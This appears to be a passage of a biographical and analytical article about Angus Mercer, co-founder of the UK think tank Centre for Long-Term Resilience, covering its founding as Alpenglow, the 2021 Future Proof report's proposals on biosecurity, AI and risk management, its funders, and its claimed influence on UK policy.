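# Angus Mercer: from UK civil servant to founder of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

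## Mercer's career before 2020 and the founding of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Angus Mercer is a former UK government official who runs the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank he set up with another official, Sophie Dannreuther, at the end of 2019. CLTR advises the British government on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), biological threats such as engineered pandemics, and weaknesses in how the state manages risk as a whole.

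The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, uses the term "extreme risk" for its subject, which its *About* page defines as a high-impact threat with global reach. A major accident involving AI in critical national infrastructure would be one example. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also fit the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them. "Existential risk" is a narrower term for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would fit this narrower definition, but Covid-19, which CLTR cites to show how much harm an extreme risk can do, does not.

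Definitions of existential risk vary slightly. Bliss (2024), writing on how lawyers might protect future generations, includes extinction and irreversible courses of human suffering. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to Parliament from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues place existential risks within the larger class of extreme risks. CLTR's work relates the two terms in the same way. The broader term has a practical advantage, because an official can want better plans for a bad pandemic without holding any view about the end of humanity.

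### Law, public affairs and the aid ministry

Nearly all the public information about Mercer's career before the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) comes from one short biography, CLTR's *Angus Mercer* page. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he is a research affiliate, also has a biography of him, but its account of his jobs matches CLTR's almost word for word, so it provides little independent confirmation.

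Mercer is "a lawyer by training", though it is unclear from this whether he ever practised. He also has a master's degree in Global Governance and Diplomacy from the University of Oxford. CLTR's biography does not give dates for his legal training or his degree, so it is not certain that both came before his working life.

The first job in the sequence was at a public affairs consultancy in London, where Mercer sat on the senior management team. Companies and charities hire such firms to predict what a government will do and to put their case to ministers, officials and members of Parliament. His clients included two grant-making foundations, Carnegie Corporation and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and the Centre for Public Impact, a Boston Consulting Group body that works on how governments can get better results. The list may be incomplete, because such consultancies usually have commercial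 clients too, and a think tank is unlikely to mention them on its website.

Mercer then joined the Department for International Development (DFID), the ministry responsible for British overseas aid at the time. He worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office, and was also the department's Head of External Affairs.

An adviser in a minister's office typically reads the department's advice, tests it before the minister decides, and passes the decision back to the department. This role is different from that of a "special adviser", who in Britain is a political appointee. A speechwriter takes technical material from the policy teams, cuts it to a few claims that a minister can make aloud, and gets the specialists to agree that the claims are still true. Both jobs would have shown Mercer how little time a minister has for any one subject.

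A head of external affairs manages a department's relations with outside groups such as charities, businesses, the press and the public. This was a delicate job at DFID. According to Devex's *Before merger, UK's FCO spent 10 times more on consultants than DFID* (2021), the department had a reputation for freewheeling spending that was not always deserved but fed opposition to the department in Whitehall. The government merged DFID with the Foreign Office in September 2020.

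DFID appears to have taken its public standing seriously. According to a university case study for the REF, the national assessment of research in British universities, academics worked with the department's Strategic Insights Team to find out which messages about aid appealed to which parts of the public. DFID then changed its communication strategy to win as much support for aid as it could. The case study is only indirect evidence about Mercer's post.

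Neither biography includes dates for any of these jobs or degrees, the name of the consultancy, or the names of the ministers Mercer served. Knowing his department is not enough to identify the ministers, since Penny Mordaunt, Rory Stewart and Alok Sharma all served as Secretary of State for International Development in 2019 alone. The order of his DFID posts is also uncertain, and he may have held them at the same time.

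The only firm date is November 2019, when Mercer and Dannreuther left senior Whitehall jobs to start their think tank, according to Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), a magazine profile of Dannreuther. The profile is about her, and Mercer's biographies give no reason for his departure. Thoughts in Between's *Future Proof* (2021) is a 99-minute podcast episode with Mercer, Dannreuther and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, but its published description is about what governments should do, particularly on biosecurity, and does not mention Mercer's change of career. The pandemic did not prompt the move, since he left before Covid-19 had reached Britain.

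### Alpenglow and its two founders

The organisation began under the name Alpenglow. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial digest of official company filings, dates the company's incorporation to 11 November 2019. Alpenglow is a private company limited by guarantee, without share capital, so it has no shareholders. Members of such a company promise to pay a fixed sum, usually a token one, if it is wound up. Non-profit bodies in Britain often choose this form for that reason.

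Mercer became a director on the day of incorporation. The Companies House record *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* lists no other director before 24 February 2020, so he was the sole director for the first fifteen weeks. Niel Bowerman, who had worked on AI policy at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined him that day, and Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson followed on 6 March. Leung and Nelson both co-wrote CLTR's 2021 report, and Nelson later led its biosecurity work. These appointments, all made within four months of incorporation, suggest that the founders settled early on their two main subjects, AI and biosecurity.

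Dannreuther became a director on 18 December 2020, thirteen months after Mercer. This is compatible with the magazine's account of the two leaving government together, since a person can spend a year building an organisation without being a director. The reason for the delay is not on record.

Sources differ on whether Mercer was the founder or a co-founder. CLTR's own biography calls him "Founder and Chief Executive", while Prospect and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk call him "co-founder". In May 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* page listed both Mercer and Dannreuther as "Founder", so CLTR was evidently using the word for each of them. Mercer was the sole director at the start and came first in that narrow legal sense, but "co-founder" is a more accurate description of his role in creating the organisation.

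The centre later took its present name, by May 2021 at the latest, though the exact date does not seem to have been published. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund's managers on a round of grants, used the new name and added that the centre was "previously named Alpenglow". Only the public name changed. The legal entity was still Alpenglow Group Limited in company filings from 2025, so anyone looking for CLTR's accounts has to search for Alpenglow.

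Dannreuther had moved around government far more than Mercer, judging by their biographies. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, she worked across seven departments. Her last post was as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. She had also been a policy and partnerships officer at DFID, where Mercer had worked too, though it is unclear whether they met there.

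While still an official, she co-founded the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a grassroots group that used data and evidence to help civil servants do more good in their careers. It was later renamed Impactful Government Careers. The EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers (organization)* entry lists workshops, events, research and one-to-one coaching among its activities. Its approach was close to that of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and HIPE applied it to people already working in government. CLTR would try to influence the same departments from outside government.

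Dannreuther led CLTR's relationship with academics and its work on how institutions make decisions and how to communicate extreme risks. She also spoke publicly for the organisation. In the Prospect profile, she divided the dangers of AI into accidents, deliberate misuse, and a slower structural danger in which whoever controls the technology permanently entrenches one set of values. By May 2024 her title was "Founder, Director & Head of External Affairs". Mercer had previously been Head of External Affairs at DFID.

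Her directorship ended on 31 December 2024, according to Endole, so older biographies that call her CLTR's director are out of date on that point. The filing covers only her board seat and does not show whether she kept any other role there.

### The urgent and the important

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) argues that it is needed because ministers and officials deal with whatever is politically immediate and consistently neglect problems that may take decades to arrive. It calls this "a permanent feature of modern government". It also argues that rapid technological advances and worsening international relations are making the risks governments face more numerous and larger. In its view, an outside body can help by doing the work officials have no time for and giving them proposals that are ready to use.

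CLTR also argues that relatively small and inexpensive changes would make disasters less likely and transform the country's ability to respond to them, and it compares the spending to an insurance premium. It believes Britain can have an outsized influence by trying out policies that other countries then copy, and by acting as a convener and an ally of the United States and the European Union.

The first part of this is easy to believe. Anyone who has worked in a minister's office, as Mercer had, will have seen a strategy paper set aside because of a crisis. But officials' shortage of time does not show that a think tank can make up for it. The claim about small, cheap changes goes much further than the complaint about attention, and whether it holds depends on what the changes are. Dannreuther also told Prospect that when the two of them started, people often "didn't know all that much about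 these topics". That suggests a somewhat different problem, a lack of knowledge, which extra help with the workload would not solve.

CLTR says its ideas come from the academic study of existential and global catastrophic risk, private companies' best practice in managing risk, and policy fields such as civil service reform and global health security. It also names "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, chiefly looking for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and social justice, in the sense of concern for the victims of events such as Covid-19. The wording on effective altruism is careful, which is understandable for a body that presents itself as independent and non-partisan. The movement's donors were also paying for some of CLTR's work.

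### A grant and a doubt

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund pools donations, and a small committee decides who gets them. In its early 2021 round, the fund gave CLTR $100,000 towards "improving the UK's resilience to existential and global catastrophic risks". The round totalled about $1.2 million across 26 grants, according to EA Funds, and CLTR's was the third largest.

Michelle Hutchinson, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, described the money as preliminary. She wrote that CLTR planned to grow and could use much more, so the committee intended to look into a larger grant in its next round if nobody else had filled the gap by then. She named Mercer and Dannreuther as its founders. She also wrote that CLTR had early on looked a little into British policy on global development and animal welfare, so its range was evidently wider at first than it is now. CLTR's later account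 of itself omits this early work.

Her account of CLTR's aim also differs from today's version. In 2021 CLTR wanted to bring policymakers together with people who study the long-run future, and the Cambridge biographies of both founders also describe a non-profit that connects policymakers to academics. The current About page puts more emphasis on practical policy steps that CLTR itself supplies.

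Hutchinson's assessment of the results was favourable but brief. She thought the founders seemed to have got to know the right researchers and policymakers, and that concrete outputs were only beginning to come. Two former officials might have been expected to gain that access, and it is thin evidence of any effect on policy. The praise also comes from a funder with sympathies close to CLTR's own, which makes her main doubt more interesting, since she had no reason to be hostile.

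Hutchinson feared that research in the "longtermist space" might not yield enough specific policy recommendations. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and much of the research CLTR drew on came from people who hold it. If they had few concrete proposals, she wrote, it would be "a major block" on the way CLTR hoped to have an effect. Getting ministers' attention would not solve this problem. If Mercer persuaded a minister to set aside an hour to meet a philosopher, the hour would be wasted unless the philosopher had a specific proposal for the minister to approve.

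Max Daniel, a colleague of hers on the committee, had a broader worry, which he described in the same EA Funds report while assessing a different applicant. He doubted that anyone knew, in many cases, whether making a given institution better at its job would do good or harm overall. For example, he questioned whether the world would gain if the US Department of Defense became more rational in forecasting AI progress. He was more hopeful about people who did the groundwork in one policy area at a time, such as biosecurity, and who had good contacts both with researchers in the movement and with experts and policymakers outside it, a combination he thought was rare. Daniel was not writing about CLTR, but two former officials with Leung and Nelson on their board fit this description fairly closely.

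Around the start of June 2021, soon after Hutchinson asked about concrete proposals, CLTR published some in *Future Proof*. Mercer wrote it with Dannreuther, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and others.

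## The 2021 Future Proof report and the work with Toby Ord

*Future Proof* came out on 2 June 2021, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Toby Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther were its lead authors, and eight specialists contributed sections on their own subjects. Most of the report lists actions the British government could take within twelve months, many with a stated cost. The list answered, at least in form, Hutchinson's worry that research on the long-run future would not yield specific proposals.

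### The authors

Ord is a moral philosopher, and in 2021 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He created Giving What We Can, a society whose members have pledged over $1.5 billion to charities, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. He had also advised the World Health Organization, the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Office.

Ord's interest in extinction comes partly from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who taught him. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would see the greater moral difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the deaths of the last 1% would also destroy humanity's future. Ord's book *The Precipice*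 is about catastrophes of that kind, and puts the chance of one in the next hundred years at one in six. In March 2020, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* related that figure to Covid-19.

Mercer and Dannreuther brought experience of government. No section is credited to either of them alone, so it is unclear who wrote what, but the presentation looks like the work of former officials. *Future Proof* rates the government's attention to each subject on a traffic-light scale, opens each proposal with a few lines on why it matters, and gives costs in time for the next Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets.

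Most of the contributors came from Oxford and Cambridge. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote on biosecurity. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung, then at the AI company OpenAI, wrote on AI. Sam Hilton and Haydn Belfield, both from the Cambridge centre, covered risk management and research funding.

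### The argument from 1945

Future Proof starts with the end of the Second World War, when Britain founded the National Health Service, created national insurance and helped to establish the United Nations. It concludes from this that progress comes unevenly, and that a disaster can briefly make large reforms possible. It presents Covid-19 as such an opening, and compares the public's desire for protection to the immunity that follows an infection and then fades.

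*Future Proof* warns against preparing only for another Covid-19. Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic rather than a coronavirus, and its influenza strategy had no plan for a lockdown. The report therefore calls for protection against extreme risks in general, including accidents and attacks. It concentrates on biosecurity and AI because, it argues, policymakers were neglecting both compared with climate change and nuclear weapons.

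Future Proof called for tens of millions of pounds and put the cost of Covid-19 at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. That figure is the difference between two official forecasts of the government's deficit, £55 billion in March 2020 and £394 billion that November. It measures extra public borrowing and leaves out most of what households and businesses lost.

The comparison with 1945 is weak, since the National Health Service followed six years of war and a landslide election. The claim that attention fades has better support. In a research paper, Hilton and Caroline Baylon point to financial regulation, which governments often tighten after one crisis and loosen before the next. Ord excerpts their paper in his own working paper, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021).

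### What the authors wanted on biosecurity and AI

The main proposals in these two fields, with one from the chapter on research funding, were as follows.

| Proposal | Stated cost |
|---|---|
| Make one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats | £1 million a year |
| Offer a prize for work on clinical metagenomics | £3 million, once |
| Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council and appoint a liaison officer | £1 million a year |
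| Screen all orders for synthetic DNA and regulate the machines that make it | None given |
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 a year |
| Bring more technical AI experts into government | £1.5 million a year |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 a year |
| Keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons | None given |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None given |
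| Give researchers free computing power for AI safety and socially beneficial uses | £35 million a year |

Clinical metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample and comparing it with a database of known pathogens. The authors put the cost at about £100 a sample and argued that the technique would have shown immediately that Covid-19 was a new relative of SARS. The £3 million would have gone to the first group to build an interface that turned the raw data into results a doctor could use. Ord's working paper was more ambitious. It proposed having the technique in use across the country within five years, but gave no cost.

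Companies make DNA to order, so a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Future Proof called for every company to screen its orders against known pathogens, with regulation if the industry would not do this voluntarily.

On AI, Future Proof called for a British version of the American scheme TechCongress to place experts in Parliament and the civil service. It also criticised the Ministry of Defence for counting a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in development could do that, so the definition excluded everything other governments were trying to discuss.

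The computing fund was by far the largest item. It was meant to let universities and charities do research that only companies could afford, including checks on the companies' own models. Future Proof also called for more money for research on AI safety, defences against new diseases and long-range forecasting, but gave no amounts. In a comment published on launch day, Belfield and Stokes cited Ord's estimate that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, which they said was less than it spends on ice cream.

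### Three lines of defence

The broadest proposal concerned how government manages risk. Britain keeps a classified list of the main dangers it faces, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. *Future Proof* says Britain is fairly good at identifying risks, but that the assessment tends to leave out unlikely and future ones. The 2017 register put the expected death toll from a new infectious disease at up to 100. *Future Proof* also argues that nobody made departments act on the list.

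Roger Hargreaves largely confirmed that last point. He was director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that compiled the assessment, and he told a parliamentary committee that the team's approach to departments was "one of support rather than audit", according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

Ord's remedy was the "three lines of defence", a structure common in finance that separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee its management and those who audit both. *Future Proof* includes his scheme, which the working paper describes in detail. A severe solar storm that threatens the electrical grid shows how it would work.

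The first line would be responsible for the risk. Ord proposed an Electrical Grid Risk Unit of two civil servants, possibly in the business and energy department. They would work out what a storm could do to the grid and how to make it more resilient, and their minister would be accountable for the result.

The second line, an Office for Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, would oversee them. The Chief Risk Officer would be a senior official responsible for how every department manages risk. The officer would assign the storm to a minister, check the department's plan and hold the minister to account if the plan fell short. One of the office's eleven staff would cover the grid along with international risks.

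The third line, a National Extreme Risks Institute legally independent of government, would audit the other two. It would employ thirteen people, including an expert on the grid. The institute would test the plan for the storm, look for risks that no minister was responsible for, and send its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer. An oversight committee would bring the three lines together.

Ord was less strict about the separation than his argument requires. He suggested the Civil Contingencies Secretariat as another possible home for the grid unit, but also wanted the Office for Risk Management to grow out of that secretariat. The officials who owned the risk would then work in the same organisation as their overseers. *Future Proof* mentions only the business department as a home for the unit, which avoids the problem.

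*Future Proof* also considers the objection that the structure would create one more isolated institution. The authors reply that the main failing is a lack of accountability more than of coordination. They mention that having the National Audit Office do the auditing would be cheaper, but think the office lacks the expertise.

Ord estimated that the whole scheme would cost £8.26 million a year. Of this, £4.12 million would pay for the three lines: about £2.08 million for eight departmental units, £999,000 for the Chief Risk Officer's office and £1.02 million for the institute. (These three figures add up to slightly less than £4.12 million.) The other £4.14 million was a fund for the Chief Risk Officer to start making changes, and more than half of it was for AI. The grid unit would cost £182,000 a year, which would pay for two people to find out what was wrong with the grid but not for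 any repairs.

The working paper justifies this spending with the one-in-six estimate, which it breaks down by cause. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims and about 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic. He gives nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together 1 in 10,000. He writes that he "calculates" the total, which makes it sound firmer than it is. He is more careful in *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the House of Lords, where he calls the numbers "rough personal estimates" and says other experts will differ. Damage to the grid is not on his list, so the case for a grid unit does not depend on the estimate.

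The evidence to the Lords describes nearly the same scheme and costs, but puts a Deputy National Security Adviser in charge of the second line. Ord is the only person named as an author on both documents.

The committee that received it recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer in December 2021. But it wanted one independent office to set resilience standards and audit the country's preparedness, work that Ord had divided between two bodies. Two of its members, Lord Browne and Lord Rees, had supplied praise for *Future Proof*, and both had ties to the Cambridge centre. The committee had also heard from 85 witnesses, many of whom wanted some independent body to challenge the government, so the recommendation cannot be credited to Ord alone.

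### What Mercer said and what he signed

Mercer gave his own views in the podcast he recorded with Dannreuther and Lewis, released about a week after the report. All his writing from this period is joint work. He wrote an article with Ord for WIRED, and in February 2022 he signed a short policy paper with Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These pieces show which ideas Mercer publicly endorsed, but not which ones began with him.

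Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer wrote their 2022 paper to influence the National Resilience Strategy, which the government was then preparing. CLTR had also published a blog post with the same title by Dannreuther and Ord.

In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, the three men proposed two steps, the first of which was reform within Britain. The National Security Risk Assessment would cover risks well beyond its two-year horizon, the three lines of defence would come into force, and a National Centre for Biosecurity would open. The signatories called a clear distinction between the second and third lines "fundamental", quietly disagreeing with the Lords committee, whose report they otherwise welcomed. They also explained that a Chief Risk Officer would not need to be an expert in each risk. The annex gives Ord's working paper as its source, so on this subject Mercer was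 promoting a colleague's design.

Britain would then urge other countries to copy the three lines and offer them a blueprint. Chief Risk Officers from around the world would meet each year to compare their risk assessments and ask why some countries had been better prepared for Covid-19. Britain would also work with Australia, Japan and New Zealand on "light structures and processes" that UN members could use to deal with extreme risks. These might lead to a formal treaty, backed by UN Security Council resolutions.

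*Future Proof* had gone further, recommending that Britain start building an alliance for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, an idea it took from the barrister Guglielmo Verdirame, and encourage countries to spend a fixed share of national income on extreme risks, as NATO members do on defence. By 2022 the treaty had become a distant possibility and the spending target had gone. The more modest version was easier to start because four friendly governments could begin without anyone else's agreement. The treaty faced an obstacle because Verdirame had linked it to an international investigation into China's part in the pandemic, and China has a veto on the Security Council.

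### The press

The press coverage was friendly and mostly about Ord. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* called the report "required reading for leaders around the world", said Ord had "spearheaded" it, and considered the Chief Risk Officer its most important proposal. In UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers (2021) thought the suggestions on AI were common sense, especially keeping it away from nuclear weapons. His one complaint was that the authors could have done more to bring Britain's experts on these risks into government. Neither article mentions Mercer.

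Chivers, who had written a book partly about existential risk, was sympathetic to the report. He reckoned that its proposals would cost less than £50 million a year, while Covid-19 had cost 6,000 times as much. On those figures, the proposals would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of another loss on that scale by 1 in 6,000. This is the best argument for the report in either article, although nobody has shown that the proposals would reduce the risk by even that much.

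His total is a little low, because the priced items in *Future Proof* come to about £53 million a year, plus the one-off prize, and several proposals have no price. But the report seems to count some costs twice. Ord's £8.26 million already included money for tracking AI progress, hiring AI experts and several other items that *Future Proof* lists separately.

### Whose values?

The sharpest criticism of this kind of work came from within the academic study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that the field rests on contested values that do not represent those of most people. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs: that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, partly because "posthuman" lives might be more fulfilling; that failing to reach that future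 would be an existential catastrophe; and that humanity therefore has an overwhelming duty to avoid such a failure, even by exceptional means. They accept that not every publication includes all three beliefs, but say the most widely read ones contain much of the approach.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that policies against extreme risks do not depend on those beliefs. If they did, a government would have little right to impose the policies on voters who do not share the beliefs. Shulman and Thornley start from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which governments put a monetary value on reducing their citizens' risk of death, for example when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Applying the same method to catastrophes that could kill people alive today, they find that governments should spend far more on prevention,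 even without counting future generations. The method needs a probability for each catastrophe, so if estimates like Ord's are ten times too high, the calculated benefits are also ten times too high.

Both arguments are about the wider field rather than Mercer. *Future Proof* relies mainly on the second kind of reasoning. It presents its proposals as an insurance policy that would save lives and money, and compares their cost with that of Covid-19. A reader who cares only about people alive today could support DNA screening or a safer grid. However, the report lacks a full cost-benefit analysis because it never estimates how much any proposal would reduce a risk.

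*Future Proof* goes further in its advice on the Treasury's *Green Book*, the official guide to judging public spending. The Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5% a year, at which £100 of damage avoided in thirty years counts as about £36 today. Part of that rate is "pure time preference", which gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. The report recommended setting that part to zero so that the Treasury would treat future generations fairly. This is a moral judgement about people not yet born, and is closer to Ord's philosophy than to an insurance policy. Many people who reject the techno-utopian approach would still agree with that judgement.

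Cremer and Kemp's concern about representation applies more strongly to the people involved. A small group of researchers, most of them from Oxford and Cambridge, chose which risks to stress and designed the institutions to deal with them. In his evidence to the Lords, Ord added that philanthropists in the "extreme risks community" might provide about £5 million towards the new bodies, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in working in them. The same community could then have helped fund and staff the institute that audited the government. Neither *Future Proof* nor Ord's working paper repeats the offer, although the working paper budgets for a head of fundraising at the institute.

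## Mercer as chief executive: staff, money and influence on UK policy

CLTR grew with people and money from that same community. Mercer has led it from the start, and its team page listed him as Founder and Chief Executive in May 2024. His undated profile on CLTR's website gives the same title. CLTR's *Strategic Partnerships and Philanthropy Manager* (2026), a job advertisement posted in June, mentions a chief executive without naming one.

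According to the advertisement, the new fundraiser would track each donor's priorities, when its grants were due for renewal and how fast CLTR was spending them, and would discuss these with Mercer and the heads of the policy teams.

### Staff and board

CLTR had nine staff in 2023 and hoped to have fifteen by 2025, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile Founders Pledge wrote for donors that year. It had eleven by May 2024, but it is unclear whether it ever reached fifteen. The 2026 job advertisement describes a growing organisation with separate fundraising and operations units. However, the job site lists CLTR as having six to ten employees, fewer than in 2024, though this listing may be out of date.

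Six of the eleven people on the 2024 list worked on policy. Jess Whittlestone ran the largest team, AI, where Ben Robinson and Tommy Shaffer Shane were policy managers. Cassidy Nelson ran biosecurity with Sophie Rose. James Ginns, the head of risk management policy, was the only person listed under that subject. Gabriella Overödder was chief of staff.

Nelson and Whittlestone had both contributed to *Future Proof* while working at Oxford and Cambridge, so Mercer already knew they were useful when he hired them. Hiring these specialists also partly addressed Hutchinson's worry, because CLTR could now write its own proposals.

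In May 2024 the board had four members: the founders, Mercer and Dannreuther; Anna Joy-Rickard, who worked on the Sahel at the Tony Blair Institute; and Richard Parr, an adviser to the Good Food Institute Europe. A board is a fairly weak check on founders who hold half its seats. That is a little awkward for an organisation that wants government to separate the people who run things from the people who oversee them. Dannreuther's directorship ended that December. Unless someone else on the staff has joined since, Mercer is now the only executive on the board.

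### Donors and independence

The $100,000 that CLTR received from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund in 2021 was small compared with its other grants. Much of the early money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gives through a process run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, a database entry, puts his first contribution at just over $1 million in the first half of 2021. The wiki's automated check does not confirm this sum because it compared it with a different grant, from 2025, but the check does reproduce the fund's entry for that later grant.

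Two other funders have published figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023) records a grant for general support. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records the largest known commitment, also for general support. Open Philanthropy is a large American grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the same grant, so anyone adding up CLTR's income should count it only once.

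| Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,013,000 |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching funds |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $527,000, plus $38,000 listed separately |

The table is incomplete. CLTR had received over $2.8 million by June 2022, far more than the two grants from 2021 add up to.

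Spread evenly over three years, Open Philanthropy's £4 million is about £1.33 million a year, or roughly £120,000 for each of the eleven people on the 2024 team page. One donor could therefore have been paying for most of the organisation. The matching offer gave CLTR a reason to find other donors, since each pound they gave would bring in another. But if CLTR raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would still have given £7 million of the £10 million total, and its share would fall below 70% only if other donors gave more than the offer covered.

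The donors are also close to one another, and to CLTR. Tallinn co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Mercer is a research affiliate. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people evaluated applications in Tallinn's 2025 round. Nine agreed to be named, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the 2022 policy paper with Mercer and Ord. This overlap gives an idea of how small the field is, though it does not show that Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed CLTR's application.

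Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* contains a claim that CLTR's funding is "heavily concentrated in EA-aligned sources", meaning donors close to effective altruism. The wiki's checker called this subjective and only partly supported. The grants in the table are better evidence for the claim, although they don't cover all of CLTR's income.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) answers that it is independent and non-partisan. It promises the government "genuinely impartial thinking" and says it tries to reflect the "experience, ideas and values of everyone working in the field". These promises are hard to keep together, because advice that reflects the field's values is not impartial if Cremer and Kemp are right that those values differ from most people's.

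In CLTR's defence, general support leaves it free to decide how to spend the money, and the grant descriptions give no donor a say over its recommendations. Some of its work has also had other backing. The Alan Turing Institute's defence and security programme supported the research for a briefing paper on AI risk that CLTR produced with CETaS, the institute's security research centre (CETaS, 2023).

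Donors can shape an organisation without giving it orders, because they choose which organisations grow. In its 2026 advertisement, CLTR's stated mission has narrowed from "extreme risks" to "extreme AI and biological risks", the two areas under which Open Philanthropy classed its grant. The wording no longer includes risk management, the subject of the boldest proposals in *Future Proof*. This may have nothing to do with the donors, since only one of the six policy staff was working on risk management in 2024.

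In the same advertisement, CLTR asks for someone who can "pick up on what funders care about" and use this when presenting its work to them. Most charities would want that from a fundraiser, and the policy teams remain responsible for accuracy.

### Claims of influence

Founders Pledge credits CLTR with contributing to three changes in British policy. It is not a neutral judge, since it recommends CLTR to its donors and its American arm later acted as the receiving charity for Tallinn's 2025 grant.

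The first claim, from Founders Pledge, is that CLTR advised the Ministry of Defence on its AI strategy and that the ministry adopted many of its recommendations. As evidence, Founders Pledge notes that the strategy describes AI as a potential extreme risk and proposes various safety measures. This shows that the ministry and CLTR agreed on some things, but not who persuaded whom, since a ministry planning to use AI in weapons had its own reasons to think about safety. Founders Pledge quotes no passage in which the ministry credits CLTR. It also doesn't list among CLTR's successes a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the change that *Future Proof* had specifically asked the ministry to make.

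Founders Pledge says that CLTR assisted the Cabinet Office when it was revising its biosecurity strategy, and that some of CLTR's recommendations appeared in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. This is plausible, given Nelson's expertise, but could be equally true of many other people the Cabinet Office consulted. Founders Pledge also makes the stronger claim that the strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". Supporting this would require testimony from an official, or a comparison of CLTR's advice with earlier drafts, and Founders Pledge offers neither. It also gives no example of the strategy crediting CLTR.

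The third and most specific claim, from Founders Pledge, is that CLTR helped to extend the time horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment from two years to five, and to bring about a new exercise on longer-term, chronic risks. A longer horizon makes rare events harder for officials to dismiss, because a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening within two years and about a 5% chance within five.

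Mercer had publicly asked for such a change in the 2022 paper he signed, though five years is still short for dangers that Ord measures over a century. Many other people also wanted a longer horizon. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a transcript from the House of Lords, a member of the committee that had studied these risks complained that "we have rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe". This peer had joined the committee partly because of Lord Rees's writing. The assessment is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions CLTR.

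In a submission to an inquiry, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) asked for an overhaul of risk management and for regular workshops in which outsiders would take senior officials through possible crises. CLTR also says that "the update to the Integrated Review", published on 18 December 2022, refers to this evidence in paragraph 7 and partly reflects it in paragraph 11. The Integrated Review was the government's 2021 statement of its security and foreign policy.

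A paragraph number is more detail than Founders Pledge provides. However, the December document was probably the parliamentary inquiry's report, because the government did not publish its update until March 2023. If so, the reference shows that members of Parliament used CLTR's evidence, but not that ministers acted on it.

### What became of the *Future Proof* proposals

The Chief Risk Officer is the most important proposal to follow up, since Ord, the Lords committee and Mercer all backed it. Hilton, another contributor to *Future Proof*, had also put the idea to the committee. His *Written evidence (RSK0092)* recommended learning from the private sector's use of Chief Risk Officers and three lines of defence. It also warned against relying too much on "highly speculative estimates", which is interesting to read alongside Ord's one-in-six figure.

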